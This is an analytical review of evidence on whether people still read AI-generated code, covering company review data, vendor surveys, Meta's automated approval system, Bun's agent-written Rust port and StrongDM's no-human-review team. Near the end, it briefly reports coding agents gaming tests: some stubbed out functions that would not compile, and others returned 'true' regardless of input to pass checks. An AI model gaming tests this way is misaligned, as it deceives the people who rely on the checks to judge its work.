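The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Review coverage fell from 89% to 68%. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, passing the share with a human review shortly after the email.

If 68% of pull requests had a human review and 84% had an automated one, at least 52% had both. At least half of the 32% that no colleague reviewed must have gone through an AI reviewer, because only 16% of all pull requests had no automated review.

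Human review also became less detailed. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that received substantive reviews still rose. The table below shows these shares as counts, assuming 100 pull requests before the rise.

| | Before | Share after | Number after | Growth |
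|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 21% | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 47% | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 32% | 99 | 9.0 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 100% | 310 | 3.1 times |

The 47% is 68% minus 21%, and He and colleagues round it to about 50%. The calculation assumes that the starting shares and starting volume come from the same months.

On these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but their attention was spread more thinly across far more code. The number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold, from a small base.

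Dividing by the growth in the number of reviewers gives about 1.1 times as many reviews with comments per reviewer and 1.9 times as many silent approvals. He and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in individual reviewers' activity, with the median reviewer commenting in about three reviews a month throughout while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to comment in only a fairly fixed number of reviews, and they approved most of the extra work without comment.

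The decline in substantive review looks steeper when measured from its peak among merged pull requests, though starting from a peak exaggerates the fall. The share of merged pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 48% before the email to about 21%. The share of pull requests that merged also slipped from 91% to 85%, so merged volume grew about 2.9-fold. The number of merged pull requests with a substantive review would still have risen about 1.3-fold, but the number of reviewers grew more.

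The amount of code rose faster than the number of pull requests. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026, according to He and colleagues, who capped the very largest pull requests in their calculation. Because the number of developers also grew, total lines rose about 3.5 times, so there were roughly half as many substantive reviews per line.

At 300 lines an hour, a colleague would have needed about 17 hours to read one developer's monthly output in early 2025 and 42 hours a year later. That is an increase from about four hours a week, which is what earlier research found Microsoft developers spent on review, to nearly ten. Few developers are likely to have had that much time for reading while also doubling their own output.

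Some of the missing comments may have been unnecessary, since a colleague doesn't need to point out a misleading name or a missing test that an automated reviewer has already caught. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational company, supports this. Significantly more developers agreed than disagreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. AI made the shift possible by clearing up small problems, but developers also reported a heavier burden and shallower reviews. Those who used AI to review did not find it easier to keep up.

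Late in He and colleagues' study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Nobody other than the author needed to read these changes, and the company's records don't show whether the author did.

### How the company kept changes moving

Waiting times rose at first, as queueing theory predicts. He and colleagues measured how long pull requests took from first commit to merge or closure. The time within which 90% of them finished rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

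Reviewers had not caught up. For pull requests with a substantive review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall delay fell because fewer pull requests were waiting for a substantive review, and much of the work went ahead without one.

The mandate's measure of success also did not reflect the change, because a merged pull request counted the same whether a colleague had discussed it at length, approved it without comment or never opened it.

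### Why steady revert rates are hard to interpret

The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, though it should have risen if thinner review had let many more serious faults through. He et al. estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened about 1.4 times as many of these reversals and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair their own work. In the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging an unlabelled one. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The difference between the two effects could have been due to chance, and the same was true over two weeks.

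Reviewers did not treat AI-labelled code more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or closure. They were about as likely as the others to get a human review and went through no more rounds of revision.

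This is good evidence that people did not single out AI-written code for less attention. It fits with a decline in review of all code, because a busy reviewer has less time for every pull request. However, the extra 20% is elapsed time, and a pull request can spend most of that time waiting for somebody to come back to it.

He and colleagues read the results on quality only as evidence against a sudden drop. Developers may have used AI for safer changes, which would make AI-labelled work look better. The researchers could link a fix to an earlier pull request only by author and repository, so they couldn't tell whether the fix repaired that particular change. They also had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

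Steady revert rates don't prove that reading the code was unnecessary. Even before coding agents, reviewers rarely caught deep errors. If the same was true here, cutting back on review would have little short-term effect on reverts, even if it did other damage. For example, the company could lose colleagues' shared knowledge of the code long before that loss caused a failure.

### Meta's growing queue

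Meta has described similar pressure on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per human-merged change rose by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. If the two growth figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines as before.

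Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, but they report that some large groups had thousands of changes awaiting review. They conclude that a process in which people read most changes "does not scale".

Meta's answer was a system called RADAR, which picks out changes that can merge without waiting for a human reviewer. It treats changes differently depending on where they come from:

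- Some programs make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old command with a new one. Meta can approve such a program once, and neither a person nor an AI reviewer then has to check each change.
- Changes from approved AI sources go through fixed rules, a model that scores how likely the change is to cause trouble, and an AI reviewer. Those that pass all three merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.
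- Changes submitted by people face a stricter default limit on risk and further checks on the author and the files involved. A change that passes can merge immediately, with a colleague reviewing it afterwards. If it also meets a stricter set of conditions, Meta drops the later review too.

The third group can include agent-written code, because developers use AI for changes they submit under their own names. A colleague who reviews code after the merge can still find faults and learn how the code works, but any faults have already entered the shared program.

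RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the paper and merged 331,720 of them. At its busiest it reviewed about 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues don't give the total number of changes at Meta, so these figures don't show what share of the company's changes RADAR reviewed.

The changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in live services) one-fiftieth as often. Meta had chosen these changes because they looked safe, so the lower rates are not strong evidence that people weren't needed. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10% of changes that the risk model rates riskiest might contain 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as a change outside it, before anyone had reviewed either.

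The rates also include about 204,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge. Any that never merged at all could not have caused an incident, so including them lowers the rate. A fairer test would take changes that RADAR classifies as safe and send a random half to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that the comparison does not establish cause and effect.

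They also claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Their other figure, a 35% fall in the time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review, makes more sense. But even without RADAR, low-risk changes might well have moved faster than others.

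Meta's approach makes sense if reviewers can't read everything, since choosing what they skip is better than letting them skim whatever arrives on a busy day. Adams and colleagues recognise that a team also loses some shared knowledge when nobody reviews a change. They think the loss is acceptable for now because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones that people usually review, but warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more.

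### Faros and the 31% figure

According to Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review by a person or an AI system when their AI use was highest than when it was lowest. Faros, which sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams, used two years of customer data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the most people used AI with the two when the fewest did.

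Faros gives no starting level for the 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review, and it is unclear whether the figure refers to their number or their share. Suppose a team used to merge 10 of every 100 pull requests without review. If the share rose by 31.3%, it would now be 13.1%. If the number rose by 31.3% while all merged pull requests rose by 16.2%, the increase Faros reports per developer, the share would be about 11.3%. Most of the increase would then come from teams merging more code, not from a change in how they reviewed it.

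The figure may also understate the decline in human review, because it counts a pull request as reviewed even if only an AI reviewed it. Faros found that AI agents reviewed 25% of pull requests, up from none in its previous dataset. Some of those pull requests had no human review, and He and colleagues would have counted them as having none.

Faros also found that the median time before a pull request's first review rose by 156.6%, and the median time in review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times as long. The average pull request grew by 51.3%, while reviewers left 25% more comments on each one, so the number of comments per line may have fallen. Faros did not separate comments by people from those by AI systems, which it says tend to be wordier.

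The results on quality are alarming but hard to reconcile. Faros reports 57.9% more incidents a month and 242.7% more incidents per pull request. If team sizes stayed the same, 57.9% more incidents and 16.2% more merged pull requests per developer would mean only about 36% more incidents per pull request. The figures may cover different companies, because Faros included any measure for which at least six companies had data. Percentage changes can also be very large for teams that started with few incidents, since going from one incident to five is a 400% increase.

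Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use. This leaves out aspects of the work that stayed the same, so the report may overstate AI's effects. It also had no comparison group of teams that didn't adopt AI. For most teams, the quarters of highest AI use were probably also the latest, so anything else that changed over the two years could have affected the results.

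Faros also has a commercial interest, since companies that worry about unreviewed code may buy tools to monitor it. The 31.3% figure could still be accurate, but it is too poorly defined to use as an estimate of how much code companies now merge without review.

### Whether review is the bottleneck

If reviewers are holding companies back, faster coding should produce longer review queues and only a small increase in finished software. One of the largest studies of company records supports only part of this account. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, using data from Jellyfish, another vendor of tools for tracking engineering work. According to Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary version of their paper, they found that AI sped up coding without any apparent loss of quality, but they found no significant increase in the number of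 features shipped and no shift towards more valuable work.

The lack of extra features could mean that work was held up somewhere after coding, but Jellyfish also reports that pull requests were moving through the process faster, which makes it less likely that they were piling up in front of reviewers. Jellyfish suggests that the limit may be in deciding what to build, in design or in coordinating teams. It also suggests that engineers may have spent some of the time they saved on more thorough reviews, in which case AI would have increased the attention that some code received. The paper's results, as Jellyfish describes them, don't show which of these explanations is right.

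How researchers date AI adoption could explain some of the disagreement with He and colleagues. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated a company's adoption from the day it started using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, but a developer there might not use the tool for another year. Faros found that the share of developers with a licence stayed flat while the share who used AI each week rose from 40% in its previous dataset to 60%. A study that dates adoption from the licence may therefore average many developers who barely used AI with a few who had begun to overwhelm their reviewers.

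Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a conclusion closer to the bottleneck account. They found that AI had a large effect on coding but a smaller one on released software, and they attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value near zero means that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

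A simple example shows how tight a limit this implies. In the standard formula for production with a constant elasticity, a value of 0.25 gives:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI's contribution and H is people's contribution. Both start at 1, and the equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If A triples and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. However much A grows, output never rises by more than 26%. Almost any further gain would have to come from people doing more or from redesigning the work to need less from them.

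Human effort includes much more than review, such as choosing features, testing them with customers and preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use. Faster review would not fix a lack of demand. The evidence for a human bottleneck is therefore stronger than the evidence that the bottleneck is review.

### Comparing the company records

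The three sources with figures on both output and review measured different things:

| | He and colleagues | Adams and colleagues | Faros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | One mid-sized company | Meta | More than 4,000 teams |
| Comparison | Before and after the target | Year over year | Quarters of lowest and highest AI use |
| Size of a change | Median up 74% | Lines per human-merged change up 105.9% | Average up 51.3% |
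| Output per developer | Pull requests up 109% | Changes up 51% | Merged pull requests up 16.2% |
| Speed of review | Substantive reviews slower than before the surge | Smaller share reviewed within 24 hours | Median time in review up 441.5% |
| Changes without review | No human review: 11% to 32% | Some merge with no human review, share unknown | No human or AI review: up 31.3% |

All three sources found larger code changes, more changes per developer and slower review. They used different measures, so their agreement is stronger evidence for the direction of these trends than for their size. Their samples probably overlap little, and Meta and the company in He and colleagues' study had different tools, codebases and rules. The main exception on speed is Jellyfish, which reported that pull requests moved faster.

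The sources differ on quality. Faros reports many more incidents, He and colleagues found that reverts and follow-up fixes held steady, and Jellyfish reports no apparent decline in quality. A company can have more incidents without undoing more changes, because engineers often repair a fault with a new change rather than reverting the old one. He and colleagues had no incident data, so their results don't directly contradict those from Faros.

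The fall in human review coverage has been shown in far fewer places than the growth in output. The clearest figures come from one company that had set a target for merged pull requests and later introduced automatic approval. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, coverage was the same in June 2026 as in early 2024 once they excluded the accounts that merged the most.

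Coverage and comments don't show how long reviewers spend reading. Google's researchers estimated review hours in 2018. A similar estimate for the company He and colleagues studied would help show whether reviewers who approved twice as many pull requests without comment spent more time reviewing overall or less time on each one.

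## What developers say they read

Researchers and software companies have also surveyed developers, because neither tool logs nor company records show whether anyone read a change. In one survey, most developers said they check generated code before committing it. In another, most managers said their teams often ship it without checking every line. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the surveys asked different people different questions. Several survey sponsors sell tools for checking or monitoring code, so they benefit if customers believe that people check too little.

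### Distrust and checking

The most quoted figures come from Sonar, which sells SonarQube, a program that scans code for faults. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) describes an October 2025 online survey of 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers and had used AI at work in the past year. According to Sonar's summary, 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check it before committing.

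Both figures come from statements that respondents rated on a five-point scale. For "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 48% of respondents completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral, 11% somewhat disagreed and 3% completely disagreed.

The 52% who did not completely agree could include developers who check much of their generated code. A developer who reads every change to a payment system but skips throwaway scripts could reasonably choose "somewhat agree", and one who checks nine changes out of ten could even disagree. The scale had no answer that meant "never", so the survey can't show how many developers commit generated code without checking any of it.

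Some press coverage missed this distinction. According to the headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code", and 38% say this is because reviewing it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's code. But the 38% were answering a separate question about whether AI-generated code takes more effort to review, not giving a reason for skipping the check. 27% of respondents said it takes less effort.

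The gap between distrust and checking also depends on which answers Sonar counted:

| Statement | Completely agree | Completely or somewhat agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI code is functionally correct | 4% | 29% |
| I always check AI code before committing | 48% | 75% |

Sonar used the first column, which makes distrust look twice as common as checking. In the second column, 71% of respondents did not agree that they trust the code and 75% agreed that they always check it, so the gap disappears. Some inconsistency remains under Sonar's stricter standard. Only 4% fully trusted the code, so at least 48% of respondents neither fully trusted it nor completely agreed that they always check it. Sonar did not publish how the two answers were related, so it is unclear whether the people who trusted the code least checked it most.

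Other measures of distrust vary for the same reason. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reports that about 46% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey distrusted AI-generated code. Sonar's survey probably found similar attitudes despite its 96% figure, since 48% of its respondents disagreed at least somewhat that they trusted the code.

A developer can distrust code and still have good reason not to check all of it. In Sonar's survey, 88% said their teams used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% for business-critical services. An unread prototype may do no harm if it fails. The statement about checking did not distinguish between these uses, so the 52% could be skipping checks mostly on low-stakes code, or also on code where a fault would do serious damage.

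"Check" is also vague, since it could mean reading the diff, running the program, or passing the code through a scanner. Of the 799 people who answered a question about static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, 57% said their team used them on AI-generated code. Someone who runs such a tool before every commit but never reads the code could still completely agree that they always check it.

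Sonar also asked respondents how the growing use of AI had changed their approach to code quality. 36% said they had become more rigorous in their reviews, 12% said they had become less rigorous and less hands-on, and 29% said they were still working out what to change. For security, 37% said they had become more rigorous and 7% less. People may be reluctant to admit to lower standards, but these answers don't suggest that most developers thought they had stopped checking by late 2025.

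### Reviewed by hand, but not line by line

The strongest survey evidence that teams leave code unread comes from managers. Hanover Research surveyed 200 technology leaders in the United States for New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems. According to the report, 62% said their teams trust AI-generated code enough to "often" ship it without checking every line by hand. The report's chart labels the same 62% "often or always", and the report does not include the question or the other possible answers.

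The 62% is a share of managers, not of code, and a manager whose team ships one change in five this way might call that "often". Nearly half of the respondents were vice-presidents or more senior, so many may have had only a general idea of how their engineers read code.

A team that does not verify every line may still review every change. For example, its reviewers might read the risky parts of a diff and skim the rest. New Relic blurs this distinction in its list of key findings, where it describes the 62% as leaders whose teams "trust AI code before review".

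LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026) reported the results that November in a VentureBeat article, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*

In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said people still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents don't follow all the AI-generated code themselves, even though people where they work review most or all of it by hand.

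Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. This again counts only the strongest answer, and many of the rest may have been fairly confident. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. Skimming is safer when reviewers know which changes need a closer look, but 68% said reviewers do not consistently know this.

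The three surveys can therefore all be roughly right:

| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor's business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 1,149 developers and managers, worldwide | Code scanning | 48% completely agree that they always check before committing |
| New Relic | 200 US managers and executives | Monitoring | 62% say teams often ship without line-by-line checks |
| LeadDev, via Kerner | 377 engineers and leaders, US and Europe | Automated review | 82% say people manually review most or all AI-generated code |

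Sonar's result is mainly about the author's own check of the code, LeadDev's is about review before merging, and New Relic's is about how closely anyone reads the code before it reaches users. All three could apply to the same code change, for example if a developer checks her agent's work by running it and then passes it to a colleague who skims it.

### More time spent reviewing

Other surveys suggest that developers now spend more time on review. In a survey by Harness, which sells software delivery tools, 81% said they spent more time on code review than before they adopted AI, according to ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*. The outsourcing company BairesDev surveyed 705 developers in more than 60 countries in August 2026, and 67% said they spent more time reviewing AI's work than a year earlier, according to Inc. Russia.

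This is consistent with the evidence that people read less closely, because the surveys asked about total time, not time per line. Developers can spend more of their week on review while a growing share of the code goes unread. In Harness's survey, 28% of respondents said these tasks took them 30% longer on average. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer changed 2.4 times as many lines after a year. If review time per developer had risen by 30% over that period, each line would have received a little over half as much time as before.

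The same surveys offer some evidence that review is slowing teams down. In LeadDev's survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 38% said review had become slower since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had become faster. These are opinions about what causes delays, and an engineer waiting for an approval will notice a slow reviewer more readily than a poor decision about what to build. CodeRabbit also sells a product meant to relieve the review bottleneck.

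Checksum (2026), which sells automated testing, surveyed 105 engineering leaders for *The State of AI Code 2026*. Although 78.1% trusted AI-generated code more than they had a year earlier, 64.8% said it needed more review time than human-written code. Even if Checksum had chosen respondents at random, the second figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points because the sample is so small.

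### How respondents and sponsors shape the results

Managers and developers give very different accounts of how much code AI writes. In New Relic's survey, 82% of leaders said AI generates or significantly reworks more than half of their organisation's weekly output. Sonar's respondents estimated that AI accounted for an average of 42% of the code they committed. In an earlier LeadDev survey of 400 engineers, also published in 2026, most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less. The questions and dates differ, but the results vary so widely that the choice of respondents probably matters a great deal.

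The surveys also differ on quality. In New Relic's survey, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at the time of review. Sonar's respondents would probably not have given the same answer, since 61% of them agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable".

The leaders New Relic surveyed may also have understood "vibe coding" in different ways. The company reports that 88% had officially approved vibe coding for production, but it uses the term almost interchangeably with "AI-generated code". A manager who had approved GitHub Copilot and required human review of every change could easily have been among the 88%, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies allow people to ship code that nobody has read.

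The sponsors' interests are clearest in how they interpret the results. New Relic reports that 78% of leaders saw more production incidents over the past year, suggests that trusting unverified code may be the reason, and recommends monitoring tools like its own. But it published no comparison between teams that check every line and teams that don't, and a team that ships more code would probably have more incidents even if it read every line.

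Sonar reports that developers who don't use SonarQube were 80% more likely than users to say that AI had increased outages. The shares were 7% of non-users and 4% of users, a difference of three percentage points. On its website, Sonar presents what appears to be the same comparison as users being 44% less likely to experience outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that buy SonarQube may also have been more careful to begin with. This doesn't mean that Sonar's respondents answered dishonestly. Sonar's headline is also easier to check than New Relic's because its report includes the exact statements and the full range of answers.

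### Skipping checks and keeping control

Interviews, observations and written accounts can show what people mean when they say they check code, though the choice of subjects can determine the result. Fawzy and colleagues collected 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources about vibe coding, which they defined as relying on minimal review of the generated code. They extracted 518 passages about people's behaviour and opinions, including 132 about how people checked the code.

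The largest group of those passages, 36%, described skipping tests and reviews. Another 18% described trusting the code without validation, 10% described asking the AI to find and correct its own mistakes, and 5% described feeding error messages back to the AI instead of debugging, which is what Karpathy did. But even in a collection about vibe coding, 29% of the passages described people testing, reviewing or editing the code themselves.

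These figures are shares of passages, not people, and one article could supply several passages. Some passages were a writer's general claims about others, such as that businesses often trust AI-generated code uncritically. Fawzy and colleagues sometimes treat the figures as shares of people, as when they write that 29% of experienced developers reported making manual adjustments or adding tests. They also deliberately excluded accounts by experienced developers who reviewed the code critically and did not skip checks. Their review helps explain how people vibe code, but it can't show how many developers do it.

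Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied experienced developers, whom this review left out. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, they observed 13 working with coding agents and surveyed 99. These developers valued agents for making them more productive, but they kept control of the software's design and implementation because they cared about its quality. They used their expertise to direct the agents and were confident they could make up for the agents' weaknesses.

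This study is the best evidence against the view that developers in general have stopped reading AI-generated code. It concerns agents that carry out whole tasks, where the temptation to skip reading is greatest, and the researchers watched some of the developers instead of relying only on what they said. It also suggests why developers might keep reading, since people who expect to be responsible for a program for years have more to lose from not understanding it than someone building a weekend project.

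Other self-reports also suggest that most developers still review AI-generated code. Three-quarters of the developers in METR's trial said they read every line of it, three-quarters of Sonar's respondents agreed at least somewhat that they always check it, and 82% of LeadDev's respondents said people still manually review most or all of it.

The findings of Huang and colleagues are compatible with developers leaving a lot of code unread. A developer can keep control through a detailed plan, small tasks and thorough tests without reading every line. Willison, for example, directs his agents closely but no longer reads everything they write for production. The study also had a small sample, people may take more care when a researcher is watching, and the findings reflect how people used the agents of 2025.

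### What reviewers say about AI-written pull requests

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with their colleagues' changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about both. Their paper on the burden that contributors leave to reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, has a matching sample, so both papers probably use the same survey.

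Almost two-thirds (64.9%) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving one. The table shows some of their other answers.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause a review over unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |

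The middle row is the most relevant to reading. Respondents relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes and more on working through the important cases themselves. Some would rewrite part of a complicated change to check its logic. This takes much more effort than approving a change because its tests pass.

Survey respondents described what they would do as reviewers, with the two kinds of pull request presented side by side. This makes it easy to compare each person's answers, but it also draws attention to the difference between the two kinds and may encourage people to describe the standards they think they should apply.

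Experiments give less support to the idea that labeling code as AI-generated makes reviewers stricter. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but more complex code made them more likely to accept a wrong revision. They may have been more willing to approve code when it was harder to judge, which is the opposite of what respondents said they would do when uncertain.

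Reviewing a single revision differs from reviewing a whole pull request, and reviewers in an experiment have no track record to consider or future maintenance to worry about. But company records also show a smaller difference than the survey answers suggest. He et al. found only about 9% more human comments on AI-labelled pull requests than on comparable ones.

### What people write about review and what projects do

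Public debate about review is even less direct evidence of how developers review code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They filtered out irrelevant and older material, then randomly sampled 3,100 of the remaining documents. Language models labelled the claims in each document, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory of how coding agents affect review.

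The number in the title is a count of documents, many of them threads with several participants, and the study does not estimate how many people hold each view. It maps 67 proposed relationships between factors such as the amount of code to review, the skill of reviewers and how well people understand the program. The researchers conclude that whether agents make review better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organises review.

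That would help explain why experienced developers report keeping control while others describe skipping every check, but the theory still needs testing. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their sources include vendors' advocacy, over-represent vocal early adopters, and may contain AI-written text. They treat the documents as arguments about review, not as proof of what people do.

In the same researchers' sample of GitHub records, over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. This trend runs against the more pessimistic opinions. People seem at first to have been willing to merge agents' work without review, and later to have treated it much like human-written code.

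How reassuring this is depends on whether the developer who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while only the developer behind them examined 21.5% of human-written ones. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the prompting developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. A project can start reviewing more of its agents' changes while each reviewer looks at them less closely.

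### How far to trust the answers

Developers probably overstate how much they read. Most regard checking their own code as part of the job, and few would want to tell a survey that they skip it. They may also misremember. To say whether they "always" check, they must recall hundreds of small decisions over several months. METR's developers misjudged their own speed even on work they had just finished, and people in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment misjudged their own thoroughness within the hour.

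Answers that make respondents look worse are therefore easier to believe. The 14% of Sonar's respondents who disagreed that they always check, the 12% who had become less rigorous about quality, and the 69% of LeadDev's who did not claim to follow every detail had little to gain from those answers, so these figures are more likely to be too low than too high. New Relic's 62% is harder to judge, because managers were describing other people's work and may have seen shipping without line-by-line checks as a sign of an advanced team.

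Sonar's figures may also be out of date. Sonar surveyed developers in October 2025, before the median pull request from Cursor users more than doubled in size and before agents wrote most of the code in many teams. A developer who truthfully said then that she always checked her AI-generated code may have been thinking of a few dozen lines at a time. Asking the same question again would show whether answers have changed, but not whether they are accurate.

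Researchers could test the accuracy of developers' answers by asking them just after a commit whether they had read the diff, then checking how long it was open on their screens. A developer who claims to have read 2,000 lines that were on screen for 40 seconds is almost certainly mistaken, although a longer time wouldn't prove that the developer had read them. None of these surveys compared people's answers with records of their own work in this way.

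## Teams that stopped reading their code on purpose

Surveys are a weak guide to how much code people leave unread. However, some teams decided that people would read little or none of their code, and later published their own accounts of how the work went.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without language models, in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves when a program no longer needs it, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun into Rust by hand.

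Sumner supervised the translation alone and finished it in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He ran about 50 workflows in which some agents translated or repaired code while others looked for faults in it. As many as 64 agents worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The change he merged added 1,009,272 lines.

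Nobody could have read all of that code in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, the middle of the range that SmartBear recommends for code review, one person would need about 1,340 hours to read the original Zig, or 33 forty-hour weeks. The added lines would take about 2,520 hours, or 63 weeks. If Sumner had read around the clock, he would have covered about a tenth of the added lines.

Sumner chose what to read. He spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read the resulting guide and a table of rules for when each piece of memory should be released. During the port he read the workflows' output and changed the agents' instructions when he saw a problem. For example, when functions would not compile, some agents replaced them with empty ones, and some wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that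 needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" side by side with the Zig. He does not mention a review by a colleague in his account.

By 8 July, Sumner's team knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents kept a necessary step inside a check, as in the original, but Rust removes that kind of check, and everything in it, from the finished program. A person comparing the two versions could easily have missed this. Another fault would have been easier to spot, because an agent had filled in a temporary number and added a comment describing it as a stand-in. The port went out with the number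 unchanged, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs that remained in the old one. Claude Code has run on the Rust port since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code. This supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping the port, but does not show how well the port works. In July, Bun was still offering the port to its own users only as a preview.

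Translating a program is an unusually good case for leaving the code unread. Bun's agents had a working program to copy and a large set of existing tests. They kept the program's structure, so Bun's developers could still find their way around, and Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old. A team that leaves a new program unread has no earlier version to compare it with, and may have no one who knows how it works.

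### StrongDM's rule against human review

StrongDM, which makes security infrastructure, went further. Its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started an AI team with two colleagues in July 2025, and they wrote a charter in their first hour. Two of the team's rules are that people must not write code or review it, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). The team supplies specifications and descriptions of what users should be able to do, and agents work on the code until it meets them. This is vibe coding, although the team put far more effort into checking the results than Karpathy did on his weekend projects.

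McCarthy says the ban on handwritten code began as a hunch and at first did not get the team very far. Agents learned to pass narrow tests with code that returned "true" whatever the input. A person reading the code would have spotted this at once, but the team instead moved many of its checks outside the codebase, which made it harder for agents to write code that did nothing but pass them.

The post describes the method in detail but gives no figures for how much code the team produced or how many faults reached users. It also doesn't say how much of StrongDM's product the team builds. Willison saw a demonstration and described the team as working without any human looking at the code. His account is evidence that the team follows its rule, but a demonstration shows little about whether the software is reliable.

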